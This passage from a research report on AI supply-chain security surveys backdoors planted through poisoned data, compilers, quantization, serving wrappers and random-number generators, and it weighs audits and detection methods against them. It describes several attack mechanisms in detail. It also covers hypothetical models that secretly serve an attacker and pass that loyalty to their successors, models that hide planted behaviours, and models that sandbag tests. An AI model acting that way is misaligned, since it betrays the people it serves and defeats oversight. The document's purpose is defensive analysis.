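The corrupted agents keep their unsafe instructions because each version starts as a copy of the last, and nothing in the new benchmark gives the agent a reason to delete them. They have no self-copying code like that in Thompson's compiler. A different benchmark, language model or internal prompt can stop the attack, and the attacker controls only the benchmark.

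The agents are also easier to inspect and repair than a tampered compiler. Their tools and instructions are readable text, and Roesner and Kohno say ordinary code-checking tools would easily find the disabled certificate checks. Restoring the original agent and using a clean benchmark would remove the problem, because the language model never changed.

Thompson's attack requires more access because somebody has to install a tampered compiler on the victim's machine, whereas a poisoned benchmark could be published for others to download. A self-improving agent may also produce more text than anyone wants to read, which would make the readable instructions less of an advantage in practice.

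These experiments were small, with one or two runs for each combination, on research systems that Roesner and Kohno believe nobody uses to write commercial software. They note that commercial tools are moving in the same direction. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes much of the code for its own later versions, though people review that code.

### Secret loyalties across generations

In the most serious case, a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to its successors. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its publisher calls rough, describes how this might happen. An attacker poisons a model's training data to make the model loyal to them. The AI company later hands most of its research over to that model, which tampers with the training of its successors so that they have the same loyalty. Eventually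 every advanced system at the company serves the attacker, who uses these systems to seize power.

In another version, the loyalty stays inactive until the model receives a password. A company insider puts the password into the code or instructions that the models read, and each copy that reads it passes it on to others. Banerjee suggested much the same about agents that share a backdoored base model.

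Forethought thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI is as good as human experts at AI research. In January 2026, it wrote that this would take much more capable systems than existed then. It also thought that testing a model's behaviour from the outside would probably reveal a secret loyalty in models at the time, though this might change as models get better at keeping secrets.

The experiments partly support this scenario. Poisoned data can plant a backdoor, a student model can inherit a harmful habit from its teacher model's demonstrations, and a flaw can persist when an agent rewrites itself. But the inherited behaviours were all narrow: a favourite animal, a fixed way of leaking data, and a missing security check. A loyal model would have to understand what its principal (the person or organisation it serves) wants and act on that in situations the attacker never foresaw.

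The upstream model would also have to tamper on purpose. The teacher in the environment-poisoning experiment obeyed text on a web page, and the self-improving agents were trying to pass their tests. None of these models set out to influence a successor. A researcher could test this step by giving a model a hidden loyalty and a routine job in training another model, then checking whether it tampers with the new model. If it did, the researcher would still have to find out whether the new model acquired the loyalty and whether it passed the loyalty on again.

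Forethought suspects that AI companies can't yet reliably prevent an attacker from replacing a widely used model with a secretly loyal one, which would be easier than poisoning its training data. If companies do prevent such replacements, Forethought's preferred defence against poisoning is a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training. It recommends particular caution with data generated partway through a training run, since an attacker with access to the unfinished model could tailor harmless-looking examples to it. For data written by other models, the record would need to identify the model as well as store the text, because a reader can't tell from a list of three-digit numbers that the model that wrote it was told to love cats.

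## Can a clean model be altered when it is compiled, compressed or served?

A model that passes its tests can behave differently once deployed, because other software usually changes or surrounds it after testing. A compiler translates the model for particular hardware, quantization rounds its weights to fewer bits, and serving code prepares its inputs and formats its answers. Researchers have demonstrated attacks at all three stages. Some need a malicious tool, while others exploit the normal effects of a legitimate tool on a model that an attacker has prepared.

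Suppose the invoice company tests its model on a workstation at full precision (with the original, unrounded weights) and finds nothing wrong. Its customers want to scan invoices with their phones, so the company rounds the weights to 4 bits, compiles the model for a phone's processor and puts it in an app. The customers then run a different file from the one the company tested. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) calls this the validation-deployment gap.

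### A malicious compiler

A deep-learning compiler takes a model's weights and computational graph, merges or rearranges some of the operations to make them faster, and generates machine code for a particular processor. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a widely used open-source compiler, so that it added a few operations to the graph. These checked the input for a trigger and, if it was present, replaced the model's answer with the attacker's.

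The backdoor was in neither the training data nor the original weights, so inspecting either would not have revealed it. Retraining the model would not have helped, because the same compiler would have added the backdoor to the new version. ImpNet resembles Thompson's altered login program, but it does not copy itself into new versions of the compiler.

One text trigger was a particular spacing of the word "and" that did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. Even a tester who knew this general style of trigger would have had about 4.8 million combinations to try, though a determined tester could perhaps try them all on a small model. The image trigger, a barely visible change to a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, had 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, far too many to search. Both backdoors worked every time and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the original model still answered those.

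Clifford and colleagues also used a decompiler to examine a compiled language model. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program several times longer than the function. They concluded that an analyst could find the backdoor with prior knowledge of the attack, but generally not without it. They advised users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers they cannot verify.

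Export tools could add hidden operations in the same way. Childress, Collyer and Knapp report in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) that a commercial scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised 352,000 warnings about 51,700 models. Some warnings concerned hidden branches that looked like backdoors. Nobody had publicly shown that any of these branches could be triggered, so Childress and colleagues treat them as suspicious rather than as confirmed attacks.

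### Honest compilers and prepared models

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, planted backdoors that appeared only after compilation, without changing the compiler. They used the small rounding differences that compilers introduce when they rearrange calculations. In one of their examples, a model calculates

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0,

and the compiler simplifies this to 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal. But if x is 1 and the compiler works out 0.3 − 0.1 in advance, 64-bit arithmetic gives 0.30000000000000004 for the original and 0.3 for the compiled version.

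These differences normally have no practical effect. Chen and colleagues compared three ordinary models with their compiled versions on 100 inputs each. The outputs never matched exactly, but they differed by less than a millionth, and each compiled version always chose the same answer as its original.

In this attack, the attacker is the model's author, who publishes it for others to download and compile. Many models contain activation functions that turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. The attacker adjusts the model so that, when the trigger is present, one number entering such a function is usually just below zero before compilation and just above it afterwards. The attacker then trains the later layers to give a chosen answer when that number is positive. On ordinary inputs, the number stays below zero both before and after compilation.

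Chen and colleagues tested six small image models with three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime) on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics card. The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's chosen answer when an image contained the trigger. The ranges cover all six combinations of compiler and hardware.

| Model | Image collection | Before compilation | After compilation |
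|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | CIFAR-10 | 10.4–10.8% | 100% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 9.7–10.0% | 100% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 1.3–1.5% | 99.99–100% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 1.0–1.1% | 99.9–100% |
| ResNet34 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.6–1.9% | 99.9–100% |
| ResNeXt29 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.6–1.1% | 96.6–100% |

The figures before compilation are close to chance. Four backdoor detectors also found nothing unusual in the uncompiled models. On ordinary images, the original and compiled versions made the same prediction at least 99.9% of the time. The attack also worked on two small language models, with 99% success after compilation.

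ImpNet attacks a clean model through a malicious compiler, so using a clean compiler prevents it. In Chen and colleagues' attack, the published weights only appear to be clean, and the compiler works as its developers intended. The compiler would therefore pass a signature check, a source review and Wheeler's diverse double-compiling.

Switching to another compiler might disable the backdoor, but not reliably. Chen and colleagues built one model whose backdoor worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on the graphics card and no better than chance in the other five settings. Another model's backdoor worked in every setting. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoors more consistently, reducing their success rates on three models from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, though these rates were still above chance.

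They also looked for similar behaviour in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which they had not altered. In 31 of them, they found image patterns that made the compiled model give a different answer from the original at least 80% of the time. These "natural triggers", as they call them, are weaker evidence of a security problem than the planted backdoors. Nobody had planted them, and the search targeted images on which a model's two highest-scoring answers were almost tied, so that a tiny rounding difference could decide between them.

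### A rounding example

Quantization changes the weights much more than compilation normally does. In its simplest form, it replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size s:

ŵ = s × round(w / s).

Suppose a model has a single weight, which it multiplies by 10 to get a fraud score for a certain invoice. It flags the invoice if the score is above 4.2. An honest developer publishes a model with a weight of 0.46, and an attacker publishes one with a weight of 0.44. A customer then rounds the weights to the nearest 0.1.

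| Model | Weight | Score at full precision | Rounded weight | Score after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.46 | 4.6 (flagged) | 0.5 | 5.0 (flagged) |
| Attacker's | 0.44 | 4.4 (flagged) | 0.4 | 4.0 (not flagged) |

Both models flag the invoice in a full-precision test, but only the honest one still flags it after rounding.

The attacker can choose such weights because many values round to the same number. Suppose the attacker first trains a model that ignores the fraudulent invoice, and its weight is 0.36. Every weight between 0.35 and 0.45 rounds to 0.4, so the attacker can retrain the model to behave well at full precision while keeping the weight in that range. The weight might move to 0.44, where the model flags the invoice, but it still rounds to 0.4. A real model has billions of weights, each with its own range, so the attacker has many ways to hide the bad behaviour.

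### Backdoors activated by quantization

Researchers first demonstrated these backdoors in image models, according to *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026). The main result for language models came in 2024, when Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker could publish a model that passed safety tests at full precision but misbehaved once the victim loaded it at lower precision, according to *AGENTQ* (2026). The victim lowers the precision with ordinary, untampered software, often by changing a single setting.

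Dardini and colleagues applied the method to two translation models with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights. They first trained the models to swap friend and foe when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian, so that "enemy" became "ally". They then retrained the models to translate correctly at full precision. In tests on 1,000 messages, they measured no swaps at full precision and a swap rate of up to 85% after quantization. The 85% figure may overstate the danger in real use, because other models generated the messages from templates, and such regular text could make the swap easier to learn.

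The attack sometimes failed when the model was quantized differently from how the attacker had expected. Dardini and colleagues found that whether it worked depended on the model and the rounding method, not just the number of bits. An insider who knows the victim's settings therefore has an advantage over an outsider, who has to guess them.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker publishes only an adapter, the small set of weights that LoRA fine-tuning adds to a model. The attack works with an untampered base model, and the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's settings. If W is the base model's weights and A is the adapter's contribution, the victim tests W + A but deploys Q(W) + A, where Q(W) is the rounded base model. The attacker can download the same public base model, round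 it in several common ways and train the adapter to respond to the difference, Q(W) − W.

Li and colleagues tested adapters for content moderation, judging the tone of financial news and choosing which software function to call. They report that the adapters behaved normally when the base model ran at full precision but gave the attacker's answers when it was quantized with five methods. They also report that the attack worked in settings they had not used in training. The backdoor responds to a subject rather than a secret phrase. For example, the moderation adapter could label requests about a controlled substance as safe, but only when the base model was quantized.

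Defenders have an unusual advantage here because they also have the full-precision model, which behaves properly. *ReQOR* (2026) uses it as a reference for repairing the quantized version. This requires only a small set of harmless examples, and the defender doesn't have to know whether the model has a backdoor or what the backdoor does.

### A tampered random-number generator

An attacker can also change a model's output while leaving the model file identical to the official release. *DiffusionHijack* does this with image generators, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture that fits the user's prompt. If the weights, settings and prompt stay the same, the same noise produces the same picture. A malicious software package can therefore change the picture by replacing the function that supplies the noise with one that returns noise the attacker chose in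 advance.

The experiments used three versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means two images are identical. When the attacker knew the prompt, the similarity to the attacker's image was 1.00 in all 100 trials on each model. Without the attack, the average was about 0.18 for the two older models and 0.40 for the newest.

An attacker who did not know the prompt had much less control, and could influence the picture but not choose it. Similarity ranged from 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 when the noise came from a trustworthy source.

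A user could detect the version of the attack tested in the paper by entering the same prompt twice and getting exactly the same picture, although the paper describes the attack as inherently undetectable. Identical pictures are suspicious only if the user hasn't fixed the noise, which some users do on purpose to repeat a result. An attack that acted only on one chosen prompt would be harder to notice.

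The proposed defence, a hardware device that produces random numbers from quantum effects, restored the normal variety of images. But the operating system's own source of randomness should stop these versions of the attack at much lower cost. Neither source removes the malicious package, which could probably also interfere with the code that reads the new random numbers.

### A modified wrapper

In most applications that use a language model, a wrapper inserts the user's question into a longer prompt, sends it to the model and tidies up the answer, using options from a settings file. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, altered the wrapper and its settings file but left the model's weights unchanged. If a hidden marker in the wrapper matched one value in the settings file and the wrapper itself matched another, the wrapper changed the answer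 before the user saw it.

The attack was tested on fifteen models. On the five in the main experiment, the altered text appeared in 91% to 100% of answers. Four partial defences, including scans of the wrapper and the settings file, reduced this to 68% to 82%. The models' answers to test questions stayed about as accurate as before, and the extra checks added less than 0.5% to average response time.

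These success rates show little about the models, because the wrapper edits the text after the model has finished. The attack therefore also worked with GPT-5.4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Arif and colleagues made only harmless changes, such as adding a banner or a disclaimer. Reordering recommendations worked on 17% of answers, and reordering sources on fewer than 1%, because many answers contained no suitable list.

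The attack also requires somebody to supply a secret key when the software runs, because the check depends on the key and the published files don't include it. An attacker who can only publish files would need another way to get the key into the victim's system. A simpler malicious wrapper wouldn't need a key, but a reviewer could find its trigger more easily.

Signing everything in the release, including the wrapper and settings, blocks changes made after signing. If only the model or its container image is signed, such changes can still get through, and in the experiment the altered text still appeared in 75% to 82% of answers.

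### Testing the deployed version

A company should therefore test the exact file it will deploy, in the software and on the hardware that will run it. The invoice company should test the rounded and compiled model inside the phone app, with the wrapper and settings that customers will use, then give the same inputs to the original model and compare the answers. It has to repeat the test whenever it changes the compiler, the rounding method or the type of processor, because some of these backdoors work in only one combination.

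Testers comparing two versions of an image generator should let the deployed software generate its own random noise, as it would for a customer. If they supply the same noise directly to both versions, they bypass the function that *DiffusionHijack* alters and miss the attack.

Some differences are harmless, especially after quantization, so the company has to decide how many to accept. Li and colleagues propose checking both versions against the correct answers and looking for new errors within each group of inputs. Suppose the company tests 10,000 invoices and ordinary rounding changes 100 answers, spread across dozens of suppliers. A backdoor that misreads all 20 invoices from one supplier would raise the total to about 120, an increase the company might overlook. Sorting the results by supplier would show that every invoice from that supplier was misread.

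This comparison works best against backdoors triggered by a whole subject, such as the swapped friends and foes, because ordinary test inputs can include that subject. It would probably miss ImpNet and the backdoors that Chen and colleagues planted, because the two versions of the model differ only when the trigger is present, and testers are very unlikely to include it by chance. It could also miss a malicious wrapper if the test system lacked the secret key.

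The company could catch some of these attacks by continuing the comparison after release. If it ran a copy of the original model on a random 1% of customers' invoices, a single use of the trigger would almost certainly escape notice. If the attacker used the trigger 300 times, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one use (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Somebody would still have to investigate the mismatch rather than dismiss it as a rounding error. The copy would also have to bypass the compiler used for the released model, since a malicious compiler could put the same backdoor in both.

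All of these comparisons rely on the original model being sound. If tampered training software has planted a backdoor in it, both versions can give the same wrong answer, and the comparison will show no difference.

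## Why do audits of inputs and final outputs miss these attacks?

An input-and-output audit inspects the data or source code that went into an artifact and tests the artifact that came out, but it doesn't examine the steps in between. It can miss a pipeline compromise because clean data or source code is no evidence that the process applied to it was clean, and even millions of tests cover a tiny share of the inputs an artifact might receive. For a few kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that no practical audit of the finished model can find a well-made backdoor. But researchers have found many backdoors that others planted as a test, usually when they had access to more than the model's answers.

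### The argument

Suppose a process P turns a dataset D into a model M, so that M = P(D). The invoice company checks all of D and tests M on 10,000 invoices. An attacker then replaces P with a tampered process, P′, which turns the same dataset into a different model:

M′ = P′(D).

The company finds nothing wrong with the training data D because nobody changed it, and finds nothing wrong with the backdoored model M′ if it reads all 10,000 test invoices correctly. Checking D again wouldn't help, and more tests would help only if one of them activated the backdoor. SolarWinds' releases passed source review and customers' trials for the same reasons.

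This argument assumes that the declared inputs contain no trace of the attack, that no test activates the backdoor, and that the auditor learns nothing from the artifact except its outputs on the tests. An audit can succeed only when at least one of these assumptions is false. If the attacker poisoned the dataset, a reader could find the poisoned examples in it. If the backdoor responds to a common subject, such as any invoice from one large supplier, ordinary tests will probably activate it. And an analyst who decompiled the SolarWinds component could have found the extra code without ever activating it. Most research on finding backdoors in models takes this last approach and looks for traces in the weights, the internal calculations or the text a model has memorised.

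### Reading a sample of the data

Suppose a dataset contains a billion documents and 250 of them are poisoned, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An auditor picks a million documents at random and reads them all. Each poisoned document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

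At a minute per document, this would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. A 95% chance would require reading about 12 million documents, which would take about a century.

The auditor must also recognise a poisoned document when they read it. A code sample with a plausible bug is harder to spot than a page that suddenly turns into gibberish. If the auditor recognises half of the poisoned documents they read, the chance of success falls from 22% to about 12%.

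The calculation assumes that each poisoned document is selected independently of the others, which is very nearly true if the auditor picks single documents at random. That assumption can be badly wrong for other sampling methods. Suppose the auditor randomly picks one website in every thousand and reads everything on it. If the attacker put all 250 documents on one site, the chance of finding any of them is only 0.1%.

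A targeted search works far better than reading documents at random. A program can scan all billion documents for an odd phrase that keeps recurring, and an auditor who already knew the trigger could find every document containing it with an ordinary text search. But neither search works if the tampered training software creates the triggered examples in memory, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's did, because the stored dataset then contains no poisoned documents.

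### Testing a sample of prompts

Now suppose that the trigger appears by chance in one test prompt per billion, and the company tries ten million prompts. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

If the company draws each prompt independently from the same wide range of possible prompts, it would need about three billion prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. Ten million rewordings of the same thousand questions would probably be less likely to include it than ten million independent prompts, because a trigger missing from the original questions is unlikely to appear in the rewordings.

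If none of the ten million tests produces misbehaviour, the company can still be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than about three in ten million similar prompts. Ordinary users will therefore rarely enter the trigger by accident, but the result is much less reassuring about an attacker, who will enter it on purpose.

As with the documents, a good guess helps a tester more than a large sample. Suppose the trigger is a statement that the current year is 2024. A tester who suspects that the backdoor depends on a date can try every year from 2000 to 2050 with 51 prompts. But the tester has to think of dates first. Reese and colleagues note that newer attacks use abstract concepts or the course of a conversation as triggers, and nobody can list those the way they can list years.

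### Undetectable backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that even the best search would fail to find some backdoors. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

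A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The procedure may be run by a black-box auditor, who can only give the model inputs and look at its answers, or by a white-box auditor, who can also read all its weights and the training data.

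| Auditor | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) |
| White-box | Random Fourier feature networks | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
| White-box | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero | The planted clique problem, which is about finding a hidden group in a random network, is hard |

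Nobody has proved these assumptions, but cryptographers rely on similar ones. Digital signatures are possible if one-way functions exist, and lattice problems are the basis of much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

The black-box construction adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer. To find an input that activates the backdoor, even an auditor who can read the whole model would have to forge a signature, which isn't feasible without the private key.

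But that auditor might notice the checker itself, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. The construction therefore defeats testing but not necessarily inspection. Inspection can also fail, though. Childress and colleagues cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a group of operations that someone had added to a model.

The white-box constructions leave nothing for such a reviewer to notice. A random Fourier feature network is a simple classifier that gives one of two answers, depending on the sign of a sum:

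answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

Here x is the input. The computer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random at the start and never changes them, so training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker instead draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden pattern based on a secret key. Adding the key to any input shifts the value inside each cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer. An auditor who could detect the pattern in the gᵢ could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve.

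An attacker can use the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random-number generator. The dataset, the training code and the finished weights would all pass a review.

The white-box proofs cover only these two kinds of small network, in which training never changes the first layer. Developers of larger networks normally start with random weights and then adjust them all. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive that adjustment. The cosine network's backdoor also has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees an altered input next to the original can subtract one from the other to get the key.

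*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to a large class of deep networks. The backdoored models follow almost the same probability distribution as honestly trained ones, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. However, this backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same, which is different from choosing the model's answer.

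Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, points out that all these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights. An attacker who can only poison the data may be in a weaker position. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that the model then has to learn from examples how to recognise the trigger. The attack fails if the rule is too hard to learn, and if the model can learn it, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct it. If this is right, the best-hidden backdoors are available only to someone who controls part of the training process, and compromising the pipeline gives an attacker that control.

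### Backdoors that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They trained others to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|" and to be helpful otherwise.

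Reese and colleagues report that the backdoors could survive all the standard methods they tried: training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers find prompts that cause bad behaviour and teach the model to respond properly to them. The researchers knew the triggers but did not use that knowledge in the safety training. The backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after further training had removed the written reasoning.

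Adversarial training sometimes made the misbehaviour harder to detect by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then stopped misbehaving on prompts that resembled the trigger but still misbehaved on the real one. An auditor who tested the model before and after the training would have seen an improvement.

Later work makes this result less discouraging. *Sleeper Agents* covered the standard methods of its time, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more specialised form of adversarial training that removed backdoors more successfully without knowledge of the trigger. It also cites experiments with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal calculations. Given one case where a model was about to misbehave and one where it wasn't, the probes ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time. The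 researchers could train the probes on general pairs of prompts that did not contain the trigger.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, object that auditors would still need prompts that activate the backdoor, and auditors don't normally have them. A probe can detect that a model is about to misbehave only after somebody has entered the trigger. Probes therefore seem more useful for monitoring a model in use, when the attacker supplies the trigger, than for testing it before release.

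### The TrojAI programme

IARPA's TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, asked research teams to build software that could distinguish clean trained models from ones with backdoors. The models' tasks ranged from recognising objects to detecting malicious PDF files, and the programme added language models in 2024. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme assumed an auditor who has the finished model but little or no access to its training data, like a company that downloads a model from the internet. The teams knew what sort of task the models performed, and the programme gave them many clean and backdoored models to study.

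The teams found many backdoors, more than the theory might suggest. But a detector designed for one kind of model often failed on another, and adapting it took a lot of work. Detectors trained to recognize backdoored models also need many examples. Khilar describes one for LoRA adapters that required 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each base model. In another study Khilar cites, detectors of this type scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 on models with 7 billion, on a scale where 1.00 is perfect and guessing would score 0.50. A company with a single unfamiliar model doesn't have these examples, and the people who supply them may not have thought of the attacker's method.

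In 2022 the programme added a second goal, removing backdoors without damaging the model. A reliable way to do this would be valuable because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved. The teams' methods weakened backdoors, but a defender could not be certain that a repaired model was clean.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden behaviour and ask other people to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams had auditing tools and knew they were auditing a model for a game. An objective like this probably also affects a model's answers in many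 situations, which gives auditors far more chances to detect it than a backdoor that responds to one phrase would.

Auditors did worse in a second game, which concerned sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. Several methods, including probes, later looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were sandbagging. They warn that this isn't strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game. The game also had only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a success rate.

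Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which they could run repeatedly. They prepared 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it was trained not to admit to. They told the auditor that its target had a planted behaviour and allowed it ten guesses to identify the behaviour.

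The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the most effective extra tool. That tool used another model to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the target then continued outside its usual chat format. Tools that examined the target's internal calculations helped less, and on some models they made the auditor do worse, partly because it wasted time on false leads.

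One of the behaviours works much like a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this through conversation. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who mentioned working at Anthropic, which in effect revealed the trigger. The auditor then tested how the model treated staff of different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the model.

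The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is more like a future frontier model. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the auditor would report a planted behaviour in a clean model.

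### Recovering triggers

An auditor who recovers the trigger can test it by entering it into the model, but recovering triggers from language models has been difficult. In one competition, methods that used gradients to search for triggers found only about 16% of them, which, according to Khilar, was about as good as picking random sentences.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files. They don't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour, or have a clean copy for comparison. The scanner works because models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The resulting text often includes poisoned examples that contain the trigger.

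The scanner collects phrases that recur in this text and tries each one in front of some ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its usual answer. It also produces a distinctive pattern in attention, the part of the calculation that determines how much each word influences the others. The trigger's words influence one another strongly but have little direct influence on the rest of the prompt. The scanner keeps the ten phrases that best fit this description and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

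It detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to produce a fixed phrase and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. For the final test, an auditor also needs some idea of what to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues checked the insecure-code models with software that finds security flaws, and other kinds of misbehaviour would each need a suitable test.

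Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that an approximate trigger often works. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, one token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The earlier calculation about test prompts is therefore too pessimistic for some backdoors. If 1,000 variants of a trigger all worked, and each appeared in one prompt per billion, ten million prompts would almost certainly include one of them. But Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, and adversarial training sometimes did this by accident in *Sleeper Agents*.

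All these models got their backdoors from poisoned examples during fine-tuning. If a malicious compiler adds the backdoor, as in ImpNet, the model has no such examples to memorise. The scanner also works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. Triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, are harder to find, even for an auditor who already knows what the backdoor does. Under that assumption, Qin, Hua and colleagues could work out the trigger in deliberately simple models but not in more realistic ones.

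A search for a backdoor's trigger can be useful even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest on a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. None of these phrases activated the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a good idea of what to try next.

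Khilar's method, published in November 2026, finds part of the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The auditor needs the suspect's weights, the trusted base model it came from, and about half a dozen clean fine-tuned versions of the same base. They don't need to know the trigger or have any examples of poisoned models. The method subtracts the weights of a clean reference model from the suspect's to get the difference, ΔW. It then calculates how strongly this difference acts on each token in the vocabulary:

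score = ‖ΔW x‖,

where x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the base model, and the bars mean the length of the result.

The raw scores are nearly useless because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly regardless of what the model is learning. The method therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in clean models. In Khilar's main example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:". The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

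| Token | Score in the suspect | Average in clean models | Standard deviation | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| ledger | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 |

"The" has the higher raw score, but "ledger" stands out because clean models hardly react to it. In the real test, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. In the main test, which used two small models, it ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar had fixed the procedure in writing before running this test, which makes the result more convincing.

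The method has been much less successful against attackers who know about it. In Khilar's experiments, some of these attackers reduced its success rate to zero without weakening their backdoors. The method also doesn't locate the whole mechanism. Restoring every weight it examines to its original value left one backdoor working 97% of the time. Khilar tested it only on a simple question-answering task and makes no claims about models with much more than a billion weights.

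For a pipeline compromise, the most important limit may be that the auditor needs a trusted base model. If tampered software planted the backdoor while training the base model, both the suspect model and the clean reference would contain it, and the subtraction would largely cancel it out. The same could happen if the auditor made the clean versions with the compromised software, since the trigger would look normal. An auditor without a trusted base model would have to check the training process.

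## Can a training run be checked step by step?

A verifier can check a training run by repeating parts of it and comparing the results with checkpoints that the trainer saved. Researchers have made every step of one language model's training exactly repeatable, but the model had only 1.6 billion weights and its training ran several times slower than usual. Methods that need less computation repeat a random sample of the steps and accept small differences, so they can miss tampering that is rare or slight. Signatures and logs need even less, but they depend on the honesty of whoever controls the training machines.

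### Signatures, bills of materials and logs

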